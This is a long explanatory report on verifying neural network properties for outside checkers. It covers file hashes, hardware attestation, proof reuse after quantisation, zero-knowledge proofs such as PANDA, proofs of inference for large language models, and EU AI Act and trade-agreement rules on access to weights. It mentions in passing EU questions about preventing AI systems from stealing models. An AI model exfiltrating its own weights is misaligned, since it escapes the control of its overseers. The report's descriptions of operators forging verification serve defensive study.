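Some claims about the product require source code. Some of the relevant code belongs to chip makers who don't publish it, so even the developer may be unable to provide it. Tests can supply some of the missing information. For example, *TAO* mentions FPRev, a tool that works out the order in which a system adds numbers.

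### Whether the product runs the checked file

People usually identify a file by its cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. The checker can publish the verified file's hash with the proof, and anyone who later obtains the file from the product can hash it and compare the hashes. The hash doesn't reveal the weights in any practical way. Cryptographic commitments serve a similar purpose when the weights stay secret.

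Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX file is often converted from the original network, in a process that is largely manual and unverified. If the product runs the original, its hash won't match the ONNX file's, and the checker needs separate evidence that both files describe the same function. Comparing hashes also won't reveal changes the software makes after loading the file, such as merging layers.

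An inspector may be able to read the network's file from a car or a medical device. If the network runs on a company's servers, the inspector sees only the hash that the company reports, and the company could report the hash of the verified file while running a different one.

Hardware attestation is meant to solve this problem. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors that contain a secret signing key. The check works roughly like this:

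1. The checker sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software that it has loaded.
3. It signs this hash and the random number with its secret key.
4. The checker confirms the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the expected one.

The random number prevents the company from reusing an old answer. If the loaded software hashes the weights at startup and stops when the hash is wrong, the signature covers the weights too. But the checker again needs access to the source code, to confirm that the software performs this check and then uses those weights for every decision.

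Attestation also covers only the machine that produced it. The company could run the verified network on one machine for inspections and send customers' requests to machines running a different network, unless customers' devices require the same attestation before they connect. The checker must trust the chip and its manufacturer, yet researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips, in some cases including the signing keys.

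*TAO* proposes a way to check a computation without special hardware. Anyone who doubts a result can challenge it, and the dispute is then narrowed down to a single operation, which takes little computation to check. Machines that run the computation correctly can still produce slightly different results because of rounding, so the procedure accepts any result within set tolerances. Some of these tolerances are based on measurements of typical errors, not on strict limits. The check makes it hard to pass off a very different network as the verified one, but a decision that depends on a difference smaller than the tolerance remains uncertain.

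### Compression and updates

Strictly speaking, any change to the weights voids the proof, because the verifier used the old ones. Developers often change the weights after training. To fit a network into a small device, they may round its weights, a process called quantisation. In *MUC-G4*, Li and Li (2025) give the example of a weight that changes from 1.24 to 1.2. Developers may also prune the network by removing neurons or connections that contribute little. Retraining on new data can change every weight.

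A developer can sometimes carry the proof over by comparing the two networks. Suppose the verifier proved f(x) ≥ m throughout the situation, and a second proof shows that the new network's output never differs from f(x) by more than d. The new output is then at least m − d, so the property still holds if d is at most m. Researchers call the second step differential verification. *SimCert* (2026) notes that most quantisation methods keep the network's structure, so existing differential verification tools can compare the quantised network with the original. Murray points out that these tools also assume exact arithmetic for both networks.

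#### Reusing parts of an old proof

Alternatively, the developer can run the verifier again and reuse results from the previous run. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls this incremental verification and describes how it works for two networks with the same structure and similar weights. The verifier can start from the list of cases in the old branch-and-bound proof, compute a new bound for each case with the new weights, and split a case further only if its bound no longer proves the property. This is sound because every bound uses the new weights, and the old proof only supplies the starting cases.

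Pruning makes this harder, because some old cases may involve neurons that no longer exist. Li and Li therefore save why cases were impossible. If the old proof shows that no counterexample can exist while a certain neuron is inactive, whatever the other neurons do, their program checks whether this is still true of the compressed network. If it is, the program can skip every case in which that neuron is inactive. They report high rates of reuse on compressed versions of the ACAS Xu networks and of networks that read handwritten digits.

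How much time is saved by reusing the list of cases from an earlier proof depends on how much the network has changed, according to *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023). A small correction may leave most cases intact, but after full retraining, starting from the old list may be no faster than making a new one.

Another method saves part of the calculation for reuse. The verifier stores a box of values at some middle layer, along with a proof that every point in the box leads to the right decision. If an update changes only earlier layers, the box remains valid, and the verifier only has to show that the new values stay inside it. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied such boxes for many related properties of a single network in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. A box saves time only if it covers many properties,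 but a box that wide often makes too many neurons unstable for the proof to succeed. Their program estimates in advance whether boxes will help, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier method that used them.

#### Proving a range of weights in advance

A developer who expects to update a network can try to prove the property for a range of weights. For example, a network might compute max(0, wx + b), and the property might be that its output is at most 3 for every x between 0 and 1. If w is between 1.5 and 2 and b is between 0.5 and 1, the output can't exceed 2 + 1 = 3. This proof covers every network in the range, so an update to w = 1.8 and b = 0.9 doesn't need a new one. The range leaves out some networks that also satisfy the property, such as w = 2.1 and b = 0.8, whose output is at most 2.9.

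In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) look for the largest such range around a trained network. If an update would take the weights outside the range, their method moves them back to the nearest point inside it. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update. But it concerns average performance, such as accuracy on an earlier task, which they estimate from samples with a stated chance of error. A network within the range could still make a forbidden decision on some input.

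*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to controllers and looks for a range of weights within which the controller chooses safe actions in a given set of states. This is closer to a "never" claim, although it covers only those states. To extend it to every input in a situation, a verifier would have to vary the weights and inputs together, which makes the bounds looser and the provable range smaller. Once someone has proved a range, checking an update requires the new weights and one comparison per weight, but no verifier.

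## Proving a property while the weights stay secret

A verifier needs the weights to prove a property, and it needs the new ones after every update. Owners may withhold them because a competitor with a copy could use the network without paying to train it, an attacker could use its gradients to find harmful inputs, and the weights can reveal personal data from the training set. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital that trains a network to predict patients' risk from their symptoms. A clinic that wants to use the network would like proof that a typo or a synonym doesn't change the predicted risk. But the hospital can't hand over the weights, because they may reveal health information protected by HIPAA, a US privacy law.

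A proof requires computing with the weights, but the network's owner can do this by running a verifier. An outside checker then needs a reason to believe the owner's result. An ordinary certificate doesn't provide one, because checking it also requires the weights. Cryptographic methods can let the checker confirm the owner's calculation while the weights stay hidden.

### Committing to the weights and proving something about them

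Suppose an owner wants to prove that max(0, wx + b) is at most 3 for every x between 0 and 1, without revealing that w = 2 and b = 1. A straight line is highest at one end of the range, so the claim is true exactly when b ≤ 3 and w + b ≤ 3. The owner has to prove these two inequalities while keeping w and b secret.

The owner starts by publishing a commitment to each number. A commitment hides the number, and the owner can't change the number afterwards. A plain hash would not hide such small weights, because an outsider could hash every plausible value and compare the results. The owner therefore mixes in a secret random number r:

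C(w) = g^w · h^r

Here g and h are public numbers, and the owner publishes only the remainder after dividing by a large public prime. For any other value of w there is some r that gives the same C(w), so C(w) reveals nothing about w. To switch to another w later, the owner would have to find a matching r, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The proof then takes four steps:

1. The owner publishes C(w) and C(b).
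2. The checker multiplies them. The exponents add up, so the product is a commitment to w + b. Dividing g^3 by this product gives a commitment to 3 − (w + b), which the checker has computed without knowing w or b.
3. The owner proves that the number in this commitment isn't negative. One way is to commit to each of its binary digits, then prove that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they form the committed number. The proof has to limit the number of digits, because exponents wrap around at a certain size and −1 would look like an enormous positive number.
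4. The owner does the same for 3 − b.

The checker now knows that both inequalities hold, but not that the differences are 0 and 2.

Steps 3 and 4 rely on proving something about a number without showing it. The simplest case is a proof that the owner knows the w and r behind C(w). The owner picks two more random numbers, a and c, and sends T = g^a · h^c. The checker replies with a random number e. The owner answers with y = a + e·w and z = c + e·r, and the checker confirms that

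g^y · h^z = T · C(w)^e

Because a is random, y reveals nothing about w. An owner who didn't know w and r could prepare a T that works for one value of e, but the checker would almost certainly choose a different one. Proofs about digits, sums and products use similar exchanges. In practice, a hash of the earlier messages usually replaces the checker's e, so the owner can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

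A proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves is called a zero-knowledge proof. Checking one usually takes much less computation than producing it (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*).

### How PANDA hides a run of CROWN

PANDA, a system by Zhong and colleagues, applies this approach to the bounds that CROWN computes. The owner and the checker first agree on the network's structure, an input x₀, the largest allowed change ε and a claim, for example that *stop* scores at least as high as *yield* for every input within ε of x₀.

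The owner runs CROWN privately and records every number it produces: the limits on each neuron, the lines that bound each activation function (the ReLU or a similar nonlinear step), and the coefficients after each step of the backward pass. For the two-input braking network, the record would contain the limits −1 and 1, the line (v + 1)/2 for each neuron, and the final bound of 0.5. The owner commits to the weights and the record, then proves that the committed numbers are consistent with each other.

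Going back through a layer's weighted sums, for example, turns the coefficients A into A·W. The owner commits to the new coefficients and proves that they equal this product. A separate proof for every multiplication would take far too long, so PANDA represents each table of numbers as a polynomial and checks the equation at random points. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a tiny share of points, and each coordinate can take about 2^254 values, so a false equation has almost no chance of passing.

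Some steps involve more than addition and multiplication. CROWN treats positive and negative coefficients differently, so the owner must prove that each coefficient went into the correct group. PANDA does this with a lookup, which requires the coefficient and its positive part to appear together in a public table of ReLU inputs and outputs. The owner then proves that the final bound satisfies the claim. The checker works out from the network's structure which proofs the file should contain, and rejects the file if any are missing.

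#### Checking a line at four points

The owner must also prove that each line stays on the correct side of its activation function between the neuron's limits, l and u. This is easy for a ReLU. The upper line must meet the ReLU at both limits, and the lower line must pass through the origin with a slope α of 0 or 1, so α(α − 1) = 0.

S-shaped functions such as tanh are harder, because a line can be above the curve at both limits and below it somewhere in between. The gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at a limit or at a point where the curve is as steep as the line. An S-shaped curve gets steeper up to zero and flatter after it, so there are at most two such points, z₁ ≤ 0 ≤ z₂. Checking the two limits and these two points is therefore enough to show that the line stays above the curve.

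But z₁ or z₂ may lie outside the limits, where the line doesn't have to be above the curve. If the owner revealed which case applies, the checker would learn something about the limits and so about the weights. Zhong and colleagues found conditions that work without revealing the case. For an upper line h and a curve σ, they are:

h(l) ≥ σ(l)

h(u) ≥ σ(u)

h(z₁) ≥ σ(z₁)

(u − z₂) · (h(z₂) − σ(z₂)) ≥ 0

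If z₂ is below u, the last condition requires the line to be at or above the curve at z₂. If z₂ is above u, it requires the line to be at or below the curve there, which is acceptable because z₂ is then outside the limits.

For tanh between −1.5 and 0.2, the line through the curve's endpoints has a slope of about 0.65, and tanh has the same slope at −0.68 and 0.68. At −0.68, the line is at −0.37, above the curve at −0.59. At 0.68, the line is at 0.51, below the curve at 0.59, but both factors in the last condition are negative, so their product is positive and the line meets the condition.

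Between −1.5 and 1.5, the line through the endpoints is not a valid upper line. At 0.74, where tanh has the same slope as this line, the curve is at 0.63 and the line is at 0.45. Because 0.74 is within the limits, the product is negative and the check fails.

These conditions can reject some valid lines. Zhong and colleagues proved, however, that they accept every line CROWN chooses.

#### Results

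| Network | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of the proof | CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer of 20 neurons, ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.0001 s |
| Digits, three hidden layers of 1,024, ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| Digits, three hidden layers of 1,024, tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |
| safeNLP medical questions, 128 hidden neurons, ReLU | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB | 0.0001 s |

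The larger digit networks have 2.9 million parameters. Zhong and colleagues summarise the results for networks of this size as 5 minutes to prove and 10 seconds to check, on a single processor core with up to 72 GiB of memory. The lookups take most of the time. For a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, they take 62 percent, and the matrix multiplications take 8 percent.

Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA only on claims that CROWN had already proved, which gave them 93 to 100 pictures for each digit network. PANDA proved all of these claims, so none were lost to its rounding. But CROWN alone often fails to prove a claim. It proved 54 of 100 claims about the medical classifier, 18 of 100 about a network that picks safe actions for a lunar robot, and only 3 of 100 about the classifier that recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine.

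Branch and bound would prove more, but PANDA doesn't include it. Each case would need its own bounds and proof. Wang and colleagues' method needed 208,000 cases for an average property of a small image network. At 20 seconds per case, that would take 48 days on one core, unless the proofs could share much of the work.

#### The earlier fairness proofs

The closest earlier system is FairProof, which Yadav and colleagues published in 2024. It proves that a network treats people similar to a given person the same way it treats that person. It goes through the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons, so the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons. PANDA's largest networks have more than 10,000 times as many parameters as FairProof's, which had about 100.

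On one of FairProof's own networks, FairProof took 66 seconds to produce a proof and PANDA took 35. FairProof's proof was smaller and faster to check, at 19 kB and 0.02 seconds, compared with 4 MB and 1.2 seconds for PANDA. But on the digit network with 20 hidden neurons, FairProof spent 32 minutes on preparation and then finished none of five proofs, because four took more than an hour and one needed more than 512 GiB of memory. FairProof's developers never released the code for the preparation, so Zhong and colleagues wrote their own, which may be slower.

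Other systems prove fairness across a whole population from aggregate statistics. Those proofs can't exclude unfair treatment of a particular person.

### What the checker still learns, and what remains unproved

PANDA hides the weights but reveals the network's structure, the input x₀, the size of the change and the claim. An owner can disguise the network's exact dimensions by adding dummy layers and neurons. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) propose a proof system for neural networks that also keeps the structure private.

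The proved claims also reveal information about the network. If an owner proves that the output of max(0, wx + b) is at most 3 but can't prove that it is at most 2.99, the checker has a good estimate of the maximum. With many such proofs, using narrow input ranges and tight limits, a checker could learn as much as by querying the network. The owner therefore has a reason to limit how many claims they prove.

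PANDA's proofs are also local, since each covers only the inputs within ε of x₀. An owner could in principle use the same equations with a separate range for each input, as in property 3 of ACAS Xu, but those ranges are so wide that plain CROWN would often return "unknown".

PANDA's proofs also cover a rounded calculation rather than the network itself. These cryptographic proofs work with whole numbers, so PANDA converts the weights and bounds to integers, using 14 bits in most of the tests. After a multiplication it scales the result back and rounds it down, which keeps a lower bound valid but can push an upper bound below the true value. A valid proof shows that the owner carried out the rounded calculation correctly, but Zhong and colleagues say they have not established that this guarantees even the rounded network is robust. In their tests, the final bounds for the digit networks differed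 from CROWN's by less than 1 percent in most cases and by 6.3 percent in the worst. Azkaban, another system from 2026, tracks the rounding errors so that its proofs remain sound, but Zhong and colleagues report that it is slower and its proofs are much larger.

Their published code is not yet suitable for protecting real secrets because, for simplicity, it uses versions of the cryptographic components that don't hide the weights. They estimate that hiding the weights would increase the proving time by a small constant factor.

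#### Missing checks

A mistake in the list of equations can let a dishonest owner prove something false. Suppose a calculation has to divide 250 by 100 and round down. The owner supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and proves that

250 = 100·q + r

The correct answer is q = 2 and r = 50, but q = 1,000 and r = −99,750 also satisfy the equation, so the proof must also show that r is between 0 and 99. Otherwise, the owner could choose any whole number as the quotient and the proof would still pass.

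In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that attackers have exploited missing checks in other zero-knowledge systems to forge transactions. Developers have a reason to remove checks, because each one adds proving time and many are redundant. Xue and colleagues wrote a program that removes a check only if the remaining ones imply it. On neural networks compiled by two common tools, it removed up to 48.7 percent of the checks and cut proving time by up to 72.8 percent.

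An outside checker who relies on a zero-knowledge proof therefore needs to see the program that checks it, including the full list of equations. The owner can publish this program without revealing the weights.

### Linking the commitment to real decisions

PANDA proves that the committed network has a property, but the owner might use another network in the product. A proof of inference can link the product to the committed network by showing that the committed weights produce a particular output for a particular input.

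Suppose a bank publishes a commitment to the weights of its loan network. An applicant submits the input x and receives the decision y. The bank then proves in zero knowledge that the network with the committed weights outputs y for x. If the bank has also proved a property for the same commitment, the applicant knows that the decision came from a network with that property. Both proofs must use the same rounded version of the network.

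The bank can prove only the decisions that applicants challenge. Because any applicant could demand a proof after receiving a decision, the bank risks being caught whenever it uses a different network. A car can't wait for a proof before it brakes, but it could record its inputs and decisions so that the manufacturer can be required to prove some of the decisions later. Such proofs would reveal a substituted network only after it had made decisions.

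#### Current costs for large models

Proofs of inference work on much larger networks than PANDA can handle, because they cover only one run of the network. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, a run takes about m·n² multiplications, while CROWN takes on the order of m²·n³.

These proofs still take far longer than running the model. Xue and colleagues cite benchmarks in which the proof took at least 10,000 times as long as the run. zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models, is faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model.

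Two systems from November 2026 prove runs of larger models. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents one and compares it with FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, with about 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
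| What a proof covers | every token of the reply | one token by default |
| Size of a proof | 106 to 477 MiB | about 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | no | yes |

Sable needs 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove a run over 4,096 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself, and Solberg estimates that the proof costs 6.4 cents. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,024 tokens when it processes 24 texts together. Pogorelec (2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

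In both cases, the provider has to run a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. The most likely next token differs from the original model's at 13.7 percent of positions for Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B. For FlashProve's, it differs at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. The whole-number version is useful for property proofs because its results don't depend on the order of addition, so a verifier that handles the same arithmetic could prove a property of exactly the function in use.

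Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users currently can't tell which model answered them. A routing service might substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the text on its way. A proof of inference can reveal either change, but it doesn't show how the model behaves on other inputs. If the committed model gives a harmful answer, the provider can still prove that the answer came from that model.

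Checks that take less computation reveal more about the network. In the protocol of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and later reveals only those along a path through the network. The user checks them in about 12 milliseconds, but needs the weights on that path to do so, and the check misses errors elsewhere.

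### Whom the checker has to trust

Some arrangements keep the weights secret from the public without zero-knowledge proofs. Their main advantage is that they can use a full verifier with branch and bound, so they can prove much more than PANDA can.

#### A checker on the owner's premises

The owner can let the checker run a verifier on a computer that stays in the building and has no network connection. The checker brings the property files and leaves with the verdicts. The owner has to trust the checker, but can reduce the risk by letting the checker take away only a list of verdicts, which is too short to contain the weights. A long log file or a certificate might contain them in encoded form.

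The checker depends on the owner's computer, which the owner could have altered to report "proved" for everything. To guard against this, the checker can include networks with known counterexamples among the tests. The checker should also keep a copy of the hash of the weights, which identifies the file the verdict applies to.

#### A verifier inside protected hardware

Alternatively, the verifier can run in a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor signs the verdict together with hashes of the verifier, the property file and the weights, using the attestation described earlier for deployed networks. The checker never sees the weights and doesn't have to visit.

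Peng and colleagues rate the slowdown from such hardware as low, compared with moderate to high for zero-knowledge proofs. But if the machine is in the owner's building, the owner has both the strongest motive to forge a verdict and physical access to the chip. An owner who extracted the signing key could sign "proved" for any property. Housing the machine in a data centre that belongs to neither party would reduce this risk.

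#### A joint calculation

*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the owner of a network and the owner of an input can compute CROWN's bounds together by exchanging encrypted or scrambled numbers, without either learning the other's data. This would suit a clinic that can't show its patients' records to the hospital that owns the network. The calculation takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds and gives the same results as ordinary CROWN.

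The guarantee assumes that both sides follow the protocol, but it still applies if they try to learn what they can from the messages. That assumption is reasonable for two hospitals that work together, but a regulator may suspect that the network's owner will cheat. Zhong and colleagues add that the result can't convince anyone who didn't take part.

#### The developer's own result

A developer can also run the verifier alone and publish the verdict with a certificate, but an outside checker without the weights must then trust the developer's claim that the verdict is correct.

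| Arrangement | Who sees the weights | Whom or what the outside checker must trust | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | the owner | cryptographic assumptions and the program that checks the proof | what plain CROWN can prove, so far for networks of up to 2.9 million parameters |
| Joint calculation | the owner | the owner, to follow the protocol | what plain CROWN can prove |
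| Visit to the owner's premises | the owner and the checker | the owner's computer | whatever a verifier can prove |
| Protected hardware | the owner | the chip, its manufacturer and the verifier | whatever a verifier can prove |
| Developer's result with a certificate, but no weights | the owner | the developer | whatever the developer's verifier can prove |

Certificates are more useful when combined with a visit or protected hardware. The developer can run the large verifier in advance, so only the small program that checks the certificate has to run on site or inside the chip. Because this program is small, it is easier for the owner to make sure that it doesn't leak the weights and for the outside checker to make sure that it never accepts a false proof.

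## When the law lets an outside checker see inside

All of these arrangements need the owner's cooperation. If an owner refuses, an outside checker needs a law or a court order that compels access. A proof needs the network's weights, and a legal right to "source code" may not include them. The European Union's AI Act contains several access rules, and they don't all cover the same material.

### What the AI Act's provisions name

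The Act's most detailed duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as networks that judge creditworthiness or keep a medical device safe. Two kinds of outside checker deal with these systems. Notified bodies, which are independent organisations, assess certain products before they go on sale. Market surveillance authorities, which are public bodies, check products already on the market. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as large language models, through its AI Office.

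Article 74 of the amended EU AI Act lets market surveillance authorities demand source code, but its paragraph on code doesn't mention parameters or weights. Annex VII gives notified bodies access to the "training and trained models", including the "relevant parameters". Under Article 92, the European Commission may request access to a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means, "including source code".

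*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills in the details of Article 92 and lists source code and model weights as separate items that the European Commission may request. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

| Provision | Who gets access | What it names | Main conditions |
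|---|---|---|---|
| Article 74(12) | market surveillance authorities | documentation and the data used for training, validation and testing | they need it for their tasks |
| Article 74(13) | market surveillance authorities | source code | they need it to assess conformity, and checks based on the provider's data and documentation are exhausted or insufficient |
| Annex VII, point 4.5 | notified bodies | trained models and their relevant parameters | they need it to assess conformity, and all other reasonable means have failed |
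| Article 92(3) | the Commission | a general-purpose model, by interface or other means, including source code | the provider's information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| Implementing Regulation, Article 2(2) | the Commission, when it uses Article 92(3) | interfaces, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and more | the access suits the purpose of the evaluation |

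A notified body could therefore ask for the information a verifier reads. The Commission could too, and it may also demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. A market surveillance authority that relied on Article 74(13) alone might get all the code but none of the weights.

### Whether weights count as source code

The Act doesn't settle this. Its list of definitions contains neither "source code" nor "weights", and no recital (the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law) equates the two.

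The rest of the Act's wording suggests that source code and weights are different things. Article 53 relaxes some duties for open-source models if the developer publishes the "parameters, including the weights", so the legislators had a term for weights. The drafting history also supports this reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have given both market surveillance authorities and notified bodies access to "source code". The final Act changed this to trained models and parameters for notified bodies but kept "source code" for the authorities. The Implementing Regulation's separate list is further evidence, although the Commission wrote it two years after the Act and it concerns only general-purpose models.

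An authority could reply that Article 74(13) exists to let it assess a system, and that code without weights is often not enough to do that. That is a reasonable argument about what the law should say, but it stretches the article's current wording.

The omission matters less under Article 92(3), which, unlike Article 74(13), gives source code only as an example of the "technical means and tools" that the Commission may request. That wording covers weights even if they don't count as code.

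Market surveillance authorities may also be able to use the EU's general product surveillance law, Regulation 2019/1020, which Article 74 applies to AI systems. That law lets authorities require technical information about a product, including access to embedded software, where they need it to assess compliance. It also lets them buy a sample under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. An authority might recover the weights from a medical device this way, but it can't buy a sample of a network that runs only on a company's servers. An owner would probably object that the strict conditions on source code make no sense if authorities can get the weights, which are often more valuable, under a general power that has fewer.

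### Which networks the rules cover

The answer also depends on what the network does. The examples from earlier sections fall under quite different rules:

| Network | Access under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft | none of the provisions above |
| Emergency braking in a car | none of the provisions above |
| A network sold as a medical device that predicts patients' risk | parameters, for a notified body, if the device needs one |
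| A bank's loan network | source code, for a market surveillance authority |
| A large language model | weights, for the Commission |

Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by the safety laws in Section B of its Annex I, such as aircraft and cars. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added machinery to that section. These sectors may have their own access rules. For example, the EU's 2018 regulation on vehicle approval lets authorities require access to software and algorithms. This wording is broader than "source code", but it doesn't mention weights either.

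Medical devices are in Section A, where notified bodies carry out the assessment that the product law requires and can use point 4.5 of Annex VII. The amendment makes clear that a manufacturer doesn't have to choose a notified body just because its product contains a high-risk network. If the product law lets the manufacturer assess its own product by following recognised standards, and standards also cover the AI requirements, nobody outside the company has to see the parameters before the product is sold.

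The developer of a loan network assesses it without a notified body. Of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit, employment and education, only biometric systems can currently require one. A bank's market surveillance authority is normally the national financial supervisor, which has the right to access source code but no express right to access weights.

The Act's access rules don't match what verifiers can do. Its clearest right to weights covers large language models, for which nobody has a working verifier. The rules don't cover small aircraft controllers at all, though verifiers can prove a great deal about them.

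### When the duties start

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament and Council say the delay was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities.

The delay also affects access. Article 74(13) lets an authority request source code only when it needs the code to assess conformity with the requirements for high-risk systems, so it has no grounds for a request until those requirements apply. A notified body's right to access parameters depends on the same requirements.

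Many networks will stay outside the rules for longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

### The AI Office's new powers

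The amendment also inserted Articles 75a to 75d, which give the AI Office powers over finished AI systems as well as models. These powers apply to systems, such as many chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first group has exceptions, including products covered by Annex I and critical infrastructure.

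Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, including those in Article 74(12) and (13). The Office may also enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, and appoint outside experts. It can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". These provisions don't mention weights, but a file of weights is data, so an inspection could cover it.

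According to Recital 33, the AI Office may not use a general power to get around the conditions that the law attaches to a more specific one. A company could therefore argue that an order for "access" must meet the conditions of Article 74(13) when the AI Office wants source code. The argument would be weaker for weights, because Article 74(13) sets no conditions on them.

When a company breaks the rules, Article 75b lets it offer commitments that the AI Office then makes binding. In principle, a company could commit to proving a given property of every new version of a small network. Article 75c provides for fines, and for daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover if a company resists an investigation or inspection. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that is up to €5 million a day.

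Article 75d protects companies' rights of defence and their business secrets. It also requires the AI Office to publish the main content of its decisions on commitments and violations, so the public might learn that a company broke a rule without seeing all the evidence.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates models then had 36 staff, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

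The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models and how much access they give outside evaluators. The requests ask companies to describe access but don't give the Commission any. If a company fails to answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

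In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament ask the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. As far as public reports show, the Commission had not used its power to evaluate a model by then.

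Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the EU had gained access to the model. But "access" can mean only being able to send a model queries, so this isn't evidence that officials have seen any weights.

The AI Office is still working out what deeper access should involve. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which outside evaluators work with a developer's internal models, staff and documents for an extended period. One question for the workshop is which kinds of access would be appropriate.

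### Trade agreements that protect source code

Some governments have promised each other not to demand source code. Under Article 19.16 of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, a government may not require access to the source code of software owned by a company from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the software.

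The same article makes an exception for regulators and courts, which can require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, if they protect it against unauthorised disclosure. A regulator that suspects a fault in a particular braking system can therefore ask for its code. But a law that made every foreign developer deposit its code before selling anything would probably break the agreement. It is less clear whether a routine safety assessment before sale counts as a specific "examination".

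The Trans-Pacific Partnership has a similar ban in Article 14.17. The US left the pact in 2017, but the remaining countries kept this clause. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It also lets governments require changes to code so that the software complies with their laws. Unlike the North American agreement, the clause has no explicit exception for a regulator's investigation, so a government might have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions, such as the one for measures that protect human life or health.

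The EU belongs to neither agreement, but its own agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom contain similar clauses. The clause in the UK agreement makes exceptions for courts and some regulators. In 2023, the US withdrew its support for a ban of this kind in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted to leave room for debate about regulation at home.

Like the AI Act, these clauses raise the question of whether weights are source code, but here a narrow reading helps the regulator. If weights are not source code, a promise not to demand source code doesn't protect them. The North American agreement's mention of algorithms may not change this, because it covers only an algorithm "expressed in" the source code, and a neural network's code doesn't express the rule the network has learned. A company that wants to keep its weights secret would have to argue that they are source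 code, though it might argue the opposite when an EU authority invokes Article 74(13).

### A court order for source code

Courts can order access even where no regulator has a right to it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court heard the case of a man charged with murder. Prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a suspect's DNA is in a mixture from several people. The defence wanted to examine the program's source code before a hearing on whether the results were reliable enough to use as evidence.

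The developer, Cybergenetics, called the code a trade secret. It offered an inspection under tight restrictions, which the defence rejected as unworkable. The company also argued that reading the code would achieve little. It estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the roughly 170,000 lines.

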